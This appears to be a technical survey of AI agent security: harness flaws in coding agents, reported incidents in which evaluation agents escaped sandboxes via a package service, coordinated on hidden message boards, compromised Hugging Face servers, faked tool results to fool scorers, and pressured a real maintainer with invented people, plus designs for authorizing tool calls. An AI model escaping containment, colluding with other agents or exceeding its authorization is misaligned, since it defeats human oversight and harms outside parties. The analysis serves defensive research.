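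| Gemini CLI | The harness relied on restricted commands and on an environment cleared of secrets, but neither protection held | Exposed credentials and a possible route to tampering with software that others download | Explicit trust for project folders and enforcement of the command list |
| Codex | A second, more privileged pass loaded instructions that the first pass could write | Malicious instructions persisted into the second pass | Separate, isolated jobs; OpenAI also documented the instruction file as untrusted |

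In each case, something passed one component's safety check, and another component then used it in a way the check did not cover. For example, reading a file may be harmless until the harness publishes the result. Meged described prompt injection as only the delivery mechanism and said the vulnerabilities were in the harness.

Such a system is hard to repair one flaw at a time. Meged found three successive vulnerabilities in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Without shell access, Meged extracted secrets through read commands that needed no approval, and finally through an approved public website, which required no connection to an attacker's server. As with Cowork's file uploads, approving the site also approved whatever an attacker could do there.

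Google made a broader change, which Meged told Help Net Security it had called an "Update to the Trust Model". Meged preferred that description because it treated the problem as structural. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory, published in April with the maximum severity score of 10. Gemini CLI had automatically trusted a project's settings whenever it ran without a person present, so anyone who could submit a pull request could supply settings that made the runner execute their code. Novee said the code ran before the agent's sandbox had started, according to The Hacker News (2026). Claude Code once had a similar flaw on developers' machines.

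Gemini CLI now requires explicit trust in both settings. The advisory also describes a fix for a mode that approved commands automatically and ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted ones, so allowing a single harmless command in effect allowed every command.

Google accepted that the update would break existing workflows, which then needed manual review. Under the advisory, operators should set the same variable to declare the folder trusted whether or not their inputs are trusted, but those with untrusted inputs should first follow Google's guidance on securing the workflow. An operator in a hurry to get the build working could skip that step and restore much of the old risk. Workflows received the fix by default unless they were pinned to an older version.

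Pillar Security also reported the Google flaws. Its *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with a public issue and ended with editing rights over a Google Cloud project, because the attacker could obtain the job's cloud credentials. As in GitLost, the extent of the damage depended on the credentials.

Witts says the vendors have now patched all the reported vulnerabilities, which confirms that they were real. The results are relevant to other users because the configurations were defaults. OpenAI's separation of jobs protects its own repository, but Underhill notes that other organisations that run several passes over a shared workspace may still be exposed.

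### Stolen credentials and borrowed access

In the Anthropic and Google cases, an attacker could steal credentials and later use them from another machine for anything they allowed, until someone revoked them. GitLost exposed no credentials, so the attacker could use the tool server's access only during one run and could retrieve only what the agent read and published. GitHub therefore prevents serious harm by keeping tokens separate from the agent, even though this didn't keep the private file secret.

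Like OpenAI's eventual fix for Codex, GitHub's stages put work that needs different permissions into separate jobs, so a compromised agent can't leave instructions in a shared folder for an agent with more permissions. GitHub also specifies which data may pass between stages.

Owners still have to check some handoffs themselves. Meged advises teams to trace everything an agent can influence to any later stage with different privileges. In GitHub's published job order, the agent's job saves a cache (files for reuse in later runs) before the detection job begins. If the agent can write to those files, a later run might load content that the detection job never examined. A pull request is another handoff, because if an ordinary build tests the proposed change before a maintainer reads it, the agent's code runs with whatever credentials the build has.

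## OpenAI's evaluation sandbox and the package service it allowed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. They were trying to pass a test, and no outsider had planted instructions for them.

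### The boundary before the incident

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes a research environment that gave each training or evaluation run its own containers. Inside them, an agent could have a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, while separate controls governed the network. Depending on the work, some agents were supposed to have no internet access or tools, while others could read web content through a centrally controlled cache or install packages through Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI hosted. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had internet access only so that it could fetch packages.

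OpenAI names three risks that these controls addressed: unauthorised outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and network activity that it couldn't see or trace to a model. An internal package service helps with all three because the containers never contact public registries directly. OpenAI's list doesn't mention agents taking over the service or communicating through it.

Many workloads also shared one credential for the service. This is convenient when workloads only download packages, but the credential can't be used to distinguish one agent from another, and revoking it for one agent cuts off the rest.

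The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret value, or flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the models' full ability. The sandbox therefore had to contain models that were good at breaking software and had fewer safeguards than the ones OpenAI sells.

### Intended and actual reach

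Let A be an agent, P the packages it may install, S the package service, I the internet, B the agents in other sandboxes, H Hugging Face's servers and O the OpenAI research cluster that S ran on. The intended graph has three edges:

- A → P, because the agent may install packages;
- S → P, because the service stores them;
- S → I, because the service fetches them from outside.

In this graph, R(A) = {P}. There is no edge from A to S because OpenAI relied on the service to do nothing for an agent except deliver packages. That made the service part of the trusted computing base, as Commey's broker is. The actual graph had four more edges:

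- A → S, because agents could make the service carry out other requests, and later took control of it;
- A → B, because agents left notes in the service that other agents read and acted on;
- I → H, because working credentials for Hugging Face accounts were exposed online and its servers had flaws;
- S → O, because the service ran on a machine in the cluster.

So R(A) = {P, S, B, I, H, O}. The edge A → B also means that a stricter sandbox doesn't protect much if an agent without internet access can ask for help from one that has it. Cutting S → I would have kept any agent with no other way out from reaching the internet or Hugging Face, but the service could then have supplied only packages that someone had copied in beforehand.

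### From a note to 41 servers

| Date (2026) | Event | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking for a missing file, and others began leaving notes too | Agents in separate containers can't communicate |
| 26 May | Agents got the service to contact the internet for them | The service contacts the internet only to fetch packages |
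| 26 June | Agents used the shared credential to obtain administrator access to the service | A credential for downloading packages gives no wider authority |
| 4–7 July | Agents' traffic crashed the service; OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and resumed testing | Closing the known routes restores the boundary |
| 8–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | The outbound network controls cover every way out |
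| 10 July | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them | Whoever holds a user's credential is that user |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories | A dataset that a user uploads is only data |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A compromised package service doesn't endanger the systems around it |

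The 41 servers processed datasets for Hugging Face's users. An artifact that looked like data could make them run commands, just as a pickle file can make the program that loads it run commands. Agents took less than 13 hours to get from the first server to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters.

Agents also replaced a trusted container image in the package service's cache with one of their own. If OpenAI's systems had started a container using the trusted image's name, they would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Comparing the image with a recorded hash would have exposed the swap, as it would have for the pinned plugins in Plugin4Shell.

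Key material from the agents' earlier break-in remained in the service after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents using a different model found it and used it to make themselves administrators again.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the crash, responders found that agents had taken over the service, but OpenAI says the leaders of that response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Others in the company had known about it for at least a week, so part of the failure was that the information wasn't properly escalated.

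In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over the machine the service ran on.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents four days later, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service.

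### Who took part, and why

OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

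OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the board. But among the 533 that were already active on it before the attack, over 90% joined in. The agents that went looking for help were mostly stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

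(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of these tasks were probably impossible, because not every software flaw can be exploited. The agents could also reason for much longer than OpenAI's products allow, and the longer they could work, the more likely they were to end up on the board.

METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how they thought the scorer would check their transcripts, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they also expected the scorer to confirm from the transcripts that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

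Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, because they thought research into cheating would help the whole group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some declined. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped to question whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The message had the effect of a prompt injection, although it came from inside the sandbox.

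Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and didn't cover the training runs in May or the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. They analysed about 1,300 very long transcripts, largely with AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, so the counts are best read as estimates. OpenAI could redact the findings, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

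### A service scoped by its expected use

OpenAI limited the package service based on how it expected agents to use it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes this as a common oversight. People who write a list of permitted destinations usually ask what data could leave through each one. They should also ask what the agent could do if it took over the destination, because it could then reach everything the destination can.

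Let L be the services on the list, F(s) the things that service s is meant to let the agent use, and T the services in L that the agent has the ability to take over. Then

R(A) = ⋃ { F(s) : s ∈ L } ∪ ⋃ { {s} ∪ R(s) : s ∈ T }.

An administrator can read L from the settings, but T depends on the model's skill and on flaws that nobody may have found yet. If the agent can contact a privileged service, switching to a more skilled model can therefore extend its reach even if no setting changes.

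Agents needed no hacking skill to use the message board. METR reports that they could post with the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users from noticing one another. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, agents began writing messages in folder names. Like Lampson's bill, the service leaked information through a legitimate channel, but the leak included tools, credentials and work assignments rather than a few bits. Fixing every flaw in Artifactory would have left the edge A → B in place. To remove it, OpenAI would have had to give each run a separate copy of the service, or give all agents a shared copy with the same contents for everyone and no way to change them.

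### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from these research workloads, required them all to run in virtual machines and cut off their access to Artifactory. It later removed Artifactory from the environment and has been building a longer-term design.

| Part of the boundary | Before | After | What OpenAI still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate containers for each run | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code | The virtual machine software |
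| Indirect network access | No direct internet access for many tasks, but shared services that had it | No direct or indirect access for high-risk workloads, apart from a cached service for specific workflows; separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster | The controls' settings and the cached service |
| Supporting services | A package service with one credential for many workloads | Isolation, restriction or replacement of every service that agents can still contact | The remaining services |

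Virtual machines alone would be a weak defense. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, escaped from a standard virtual machine three times, including after the tester updated the software. The test involved only one tester's machine, but Schneier endorsed the conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain such an agent in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026). During the July incident, two agents had already gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

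OpenAI therefore wants several controls that don't depend on one another. If each of two network controls had a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent could exploit, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1%. But if both controls permit the same service, an agent that takes over that service gets past both. Something close to this happened on 9 July. One of the agents that controlled its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly and was stopped by the network controls, but then got out through Artifactory. Restrictions on supporting services may matter more than extra layers.

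They are also hard to complete. Green reports that in late September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted a remote chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. DNS is another supporting service that people seldom think of as a way out of a sandbox.

### The evidence for supervision

OpenAI already had safeguards that it hadn't applied to this evaluation. Its products run with standing instructions to stay within bounds, and Codex can use a second model to review actions that need extra permission. OpenAI also monitored the written reasoning of many models during training but not during these tests. Afterwards, it estimated what each safeguard would have achieved.

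| Safeguard | OpenAI's estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Production harness and system prompt | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold | Preliminary, from a test that OpenAI built after the incident |
| Automatic review of actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | Preliminary, from runs already known to be part of the incident |
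| Monitoring of reasoning | It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face | Made with hindsight, about the monitors that OpenAI runs now |

A 100-fold drop would be very large for a change that takes so little effort. However, OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another, and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. If the same factor applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would remain, and a single agent that finds a way out can tell the others. But with so few participants, the board might never have attracted the rest, and the true benefit would then be larger.

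The figures for automatic review don't include how often it would have interrupted harmless work. The estimate for the reasoning monitors is the most favourable to OpenAI, because the company improved the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour for its review of the incident. Still, a day's warning would have been enough to prevent the whole intrusion if someone had acted on it.

Nobody stopped the evaluation after the alert on 27 June. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential storage and took over a machine in the cluster. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

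A monitor also depends on the record it reads. METR found false tool results in at least 96 of its transcripts, all apparently small tests by agents trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Either way, the component that records an agent's actions belongs in the trusted computing base and must be outside the agent's reach.

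Unlike the new limits, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could have detected the message board in May, when agents were using only permissions they were supposed to have.

### Whether sandboxing is enough

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different outcome and that the industry needs a way to score sandboxes. The incident partly supports this view, because an administrator could have found a shared credential, a known kernel flaw and a package service with a route to the internet without knowing anything about AI.

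Green raises a problem that better configuration doesn't solve. In the central passage, quoted by Willison (2026), Green compares the incident to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. A worm made of text needs a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that will pass the message on. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they left instructions in a shared package cache, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green argues that the ingredients for a worm would still be there if the cache were email, Slack or shared documents and the test runs were personal assistants belonging to different people. Green adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections, although nobody has yet seen one spread outside a test.

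The two arguments fit different situations. Agents in a hacking test don't need to contact one another, so OpenAI can remove the edge A → B without losing anything, but an assistant that answers email is useless without that edge. Even if every sandbox worked perfectly, the message would still spread, because each assistant would be doing something its owner had permitted. GitHub's approach of filtering text by its author would help less here, since a message from a colleague's hijacked assistant comes from a sender the recipient trusts.

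Supervision may be better suited to this threat than to theft. Suppose a hijacked assistant writes to m others, and each obeys and passes the message on with probability s. The worm keeps spreading only if ms is greater than 1. With m = 50 and s = 3%, each hijacked assistant hijacks 1.5 others on average. If filters and training reduce s to 1%, the average falls to 0.5 and the worm dies out, even though some messages still succeed. Capping the number of people an assistant can write to also lowers ms. Neither measure protects the first assistants the message reaches, so their owners still depend on limits on what each assistant can read and change.

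### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

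In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox or tried to. AISI intended agents to have internet access, so the graph of what they could reach was accurate, but it was wrong about how they would use that access. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it didn't reconsider soon enough as their abilities grew. Anthropic reported four incidents with a different cause. In an evaluation partner's tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access when a configuration error had left it connected.

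Some features of the OpenAI incident still recurred in AISI's runs. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used its accounts. A public website served the same purpose as OpenAI's package service.

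AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run and to require a reason for each grant of internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, since an agent that needs to download a tool doesn't need to open accounts or write to strangers.

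## Permission to use a tool and permission for a particular action

Permission to use a tool usually covers far more than the task requires. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download software, and some used it to write to strangers. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds has a similar problem, because the agent can use the same tool to pay a thief.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) found that widely used agent frameworks check by default which tools an agent may use, but not whether a particular call is acceptable. The paper calls the first check "capability gating", a term that refers here to a list of tools, not to capability tokens.

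### What the frameworks check

In the study's threat model, the application, the harness and the tools are trusted, but the language model is not. The adversary controls content that the model reads, such as an email, a web page or the output of an earlier tool, but can't change any code or the policy. Mellafe Zuvic assumes that an injection can succeed and examines what the software does with the resulting call, regardless of whether an email or a backdoor in the model caused it. Trusting the tools is a large assumption, because the tool that secretly deleted a password file in Joos and Pradel's tests would pass any check on its arguments.

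For the audit, Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the public source code of four products, looking for a fixed rule that compares the values in a call with a policy before the tool runs and blocks the call when the result is uncertain. LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex are general libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

| Framework | Default checks | Values that pass unchecked |
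|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and its input usually has the right form | Any well-formed value |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Any value the tool accepts |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a list, and the Stripe key covers that type of operation | Amount, currency, customer, payment and redirect address, among others |

To confirm the finding in running code, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out on a mock payment system, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test. These tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call, but not how often models produce one. In a separate benchmark by the same researcher, 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models.

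The frameworks leave authorisation to the developer, so the study calls the gap a design choice that needs hardening rather than a vulnerability. LangChain has since made it easier to add a check on arguments. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer can supply a function that uses a call's arguments to determine whether to pause for a person's approval. The function runs again when the agent resumes. If it returns a different result the second time, the tool can run even though the reviewer rejected the call.

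### A refund to the wrong account

Suppose a customer who paid $80 by card for a jacket (order 1001) asks a shop's support agent for a refund. The agent opens the jacket's product page, where an attacker has hidden instructions in a review. The model then requests a refund of $450 on order 1001, payable to account X, which belongs to the attacker.

A list of allowed tools accepts this call because issuing refunds is the agent's job. A check on the form of the input also accepts it because 450 is a number and X is a valid account. A rule about the amount may allow it too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service that checks agents' tool calls against written rules. A sample rule in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* would allow the attacker's refund because it lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500.

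A better check compares the call with facts the model can't alter. Let u be the customer who is logged in, and let the call request amount m for payee p on order o. With a limit L on any single refund, the checker allows the call only if all three conditions hold:

- owner(o) = u
- p = card(o)
- 0 < m ≤ min(L, paid(o) − refunded(o))

The login system supplies u, and the shop's database supplies the owner, the card, and the amounts paid and already refunded.

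| Check | Fact from outside the model | Result for the attacker's call |
|---|---|---|
| User | Order 1001 belongs to the logged-in customer | Accepted |
| Payee | The customer paid with a card, not from account X | Refused |
| Order balance | $80 paid, nothing refunded | Refused |
| Limit | $500 for each refund | Accepted |

With all these checks in place, the injected text can cause a payment of at most $80 on this order, and only to the customer's own card.

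A checker has to consider the payee and the order together. ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built, compares each argument separately with a list or a ceiling. It refused the change of payout account because the mock merchant had only one approved account. A shop with thousands of customers would need a long list, and an attacker who was also a customer would be on it. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that learned from each refusal. It also accepted all ten harmless calls in one test, but with a sample that small, the true false-refusal rate could be as high as about 26%.

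AWS's rules can't make the full comparison by themselves. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, they can read only the caller's identity and the tool's input, so another trusted component has to look up the order. A developer can easily overlook this. An example rule in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the model's call, so injected text could lead the model to supply a recent date.

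A limit on each refund also doesn't cap the total, since ten refunds of $499 come to $4,990. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a newer rule language that can take earlier calls into account, for example by requiring a supervisor's recent approval of the same charge. However, the history covers only one session, and the application has to label each request with the right session. Checking the balance in the shop's database works across all sessions, as long as the shop processes refunds on an order one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous calls could each refund the same remaining $80.

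### How AgentCap issues and checks a token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, published in November, replace an agent's standing access with a short-lived capability token for each call. The design adds three trusted components: a wrapper that receives the agent's calls, a policy engine that issues tokens, and a gateway in front of the MCP servers. A refund would go through these steps:

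1. The agent proposes the call and declares an intent from a fixed list. The model chooses the intent, so it is no evidence of good faith, but it stops the agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose for another.
2. The policy engine checks that the tool is in its catalogue, the policy permits the intent, and the protected arguments come from acceptable sources. It also checks the agent's trust score, whether the agent is in quarantine, whether it holds tokens for any required earlier steps, and whether the new token would create a forbidden combination.
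3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and intent. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and confirms that the token is still valid, has a call left, and matches the agent, action and resource. It then forwards the call.

If the engine refuses an action, it records the reason and returns it to the agent, which can try a permitted alternative. Each refusal reduces the agent's trust score by 30%. A starting score of 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one refusal, 0.39 after two and 0.27 after three. The agent loses permission to write after the second refusal and all its tokens after the third. An attacker could exploit this to shut an agent down, but that is usually better than letting the agent keep probing.

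The token contains neither the payee nor the amount. AgentCap checks where the values of protected arguments came from before it issues the token, and it relies on the wrapper to send the tool the same arguments. Account X appears only in a product review, which the policy would label untrusted, so the engine refuses the refund. It would accept the customer's card number if that also appeared in a trusted order record.

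A check on sources can't replace the shop's check on the order. The banking policy protects the recipient but not the amount, and a refund policy written the same way would allow $450 to go to the customer's own card. AgentCap's tests also treat the user's request as trusted. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but a shop's customer may be trying to cheat, so the policy would have to label customers' messages untrusted.

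### Passing authority to another agent

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent in the same session. Let a be the action in the original token, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time, and d the number of times that agents may pass the authority on. The new token's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

Since d falls at every step, a chain of delegation has to end, and no agent in it can have more calls or a later expiry than the first. The gateway checks every link back to the token that the policy engine issued. The ability to message another agent doesn't grant any authority. By contrast, OpenAI's agents could share Hugging Face credentials with one another because those worked for anyone who held them.

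These conditions compare each new token only with its parent. If a supervising agent with one permitted call gives tokens to three workers, the workers could make three refunds unless the gateway counts their calls together. The supervisor also can't restrict a worker to a narrower resource. *DelegateGuard* (2026) lets an agent narrow any part of a grant, including the permitted operations and the destinations for data.

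Narrowing prevents authority from growing, but someone still has to decide how much the first agent needs. *CAPMAS* (2026) makes this point about macaroons, tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. If the first token covers every order in the shop, the workers' tokens may cover every order too.

### Attacks blocked and tasks completed

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks that contain injected instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The researchers ran both collections on two OpenAI models, with and without AgentCap. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and didn't change them after seeing the results.

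| Test and model | Attack success without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

The reductions in attack success are large enough to be convincing even though each condition ran only once. AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes a policy at the start of each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap, and it let more attacks through. Its policies often blocked legitimate values that the model hadn't anticipated.

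The median times for AgentCap's checks are below 0.2 milliseconds. Their main drawback is that they block legitimate work. Task completion fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points even without an attack. The drop could be larger in practice, because the people who wrote the policies knew which tasks the agents would face, while a shop can't list every request in advance.

The policies had gaps, despite the zeros for GPT-5.4. Some attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled untrusted. GPT-5.4 may not have made the calls that would have exploited those gaps. The attacks were also a fixed set, so the results don't show how AgentCap would fare against an attacker who had studied its policies.

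### What the guarantee covers

Let P be the set of calls that the policy permits and E(c) everything that call c can read, change or cause to run. If every effect passes through the checker, the agent's reach is

R(A) = ⋃ { E(c) : c ∈ P }.

This formula doesn't depend on the model's intentions. Flaws in the tools still matter, because E(c) includes whatever a permitted call can do to a faulty tool, as OpenAI found with its package service. If the agent can also contact a service s directly, the formula gains {s} ∪ R(s). For instance, a support agent with a shell and access to the shop's payment key could skip the refund tool and send money itself. Shell access is also hard to govern this way, because the argument to a shell call is a whole program.

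A checker also doesn't prevent harm that the policy permits. The shop's agent could still refund $80 for a jacket the customer has kept, or refund every order that qualifies. It could give a customer false information without calling any tool, and some of the attacks that got past AgentCap were meant only to change the agent's reply.

The checker also stops agents from exceeding their authorisation when no attacker is involved. It applies the same limit whether an agent raises a refund to please an angry customer or to follow an attacker's instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models and found that they exceeded their authorisation in 23.5% of cases under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% under malicious injections.

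### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even when someone prepares the policy in advance. If a model sets the limits on its own call, an injection that corrupts the call can corrupt the limits too. *ToolFence* (2026) tries to avoid this by having a separate model write the permissions from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before it sees any untrusted content. That blocks the injection, but the model can still misunderstand the request.

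In AWS's Greenlight service, which AWS previewed in December 2026, a language model drafts rules from business documents and records of past tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service then uses mathematical logic to find conflicts between rules, and that teams approve each policy before it takes effect. Drafting from a company's own procedures seems reasonable if someone reviews the result. Drafting from past tool calls is riskier, because they may include calls that an attacker caused, and a hurried reviewer could approve a rule that allows such calls in future.

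Model-written rules can contain serious errors. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model writing rules in a single attempt left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one. In the refund example, this omission would let a customer claim a refund on someone else's order. The single attempt was the paper's baseline, so a more careful process should do better. People also leave things out. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026) used one model to write rules and another step to criticise them. The resulting rules covered substantially more of a written specification than earlier hand-coded rules.

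Each missing condition adds calls to P and extends the agent's reach. Logical analysis can catch some of these errors. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to an exception, which looks stricter but lets through orders that the old rule blocked. The analysis flags the change as more permissive. But it can't detect a missing rule if nobody wrote down the requirement. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* acknowledges that validation doesn't confirm that a policy says what its author meant. An administrator might, for example, write a $2,500 limit in cents for a tool that counts in dollars, which would let the agent refund up to $250,000.

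An overly strict policy is easier to notice than an overly loose one, because customers complain when they don't get their refunds, but nobody complains about a loose policy until someone exploits it. Greenlight can show which past calls a proposed rule would block, but this reveals that a policy is too loose only if the records include a bad call. A shop can add bad calls of its own, such as the $450 refund to account X, and check after every change that the policy still blocks them.

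## Agent code that a compiler checks before it runs

A rule about a tool call's arguments is of little use when the argument is a whole program. Some researchers therefore use the programming language to enforce the security boundary. The model may write any program, but the program runs only if a trusted compiler accepts it. A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and can reject one that breaks the language's rules.

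A compiler can prevent a kind of leak that an operating-system sandbox can't. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a private file and to send text to the company that hosts its model. A sandbox has to allow both operations, even though together they can give the company the file. A compiler can check whether data from the file could end up in the text the agent sends.

### CaMeL and the separation of planning from data

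CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks the flow of data while an agent's program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the values the plan needs. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments.

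Instructions hidden in an email can't change the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email, but they can change a value the plan uses, such as an address that the quarantined model extracts. The policy therefore has to block unsafe uses of that address.

CaMeL checks a call only when the plan reaches it, possibly after much of the work is done. CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It works out every order in which the steps could happen and tests them against rules, such as one requiring approval before a computer is isolated. It covers 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. Most of the others depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT rejected all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The rules were chosen because CaMeL can't easily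 express them, so this result doesn't show how often the extra check would matter.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The privileged model writes one plan with branches for different situations, and the run stops if a second check of the screen indicates an attack.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about data flow, partly because a Python program's types are known only when it runs. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, instead chose Scala, whose compiler checks types before the program runs.

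### How Scala's types record what code can use

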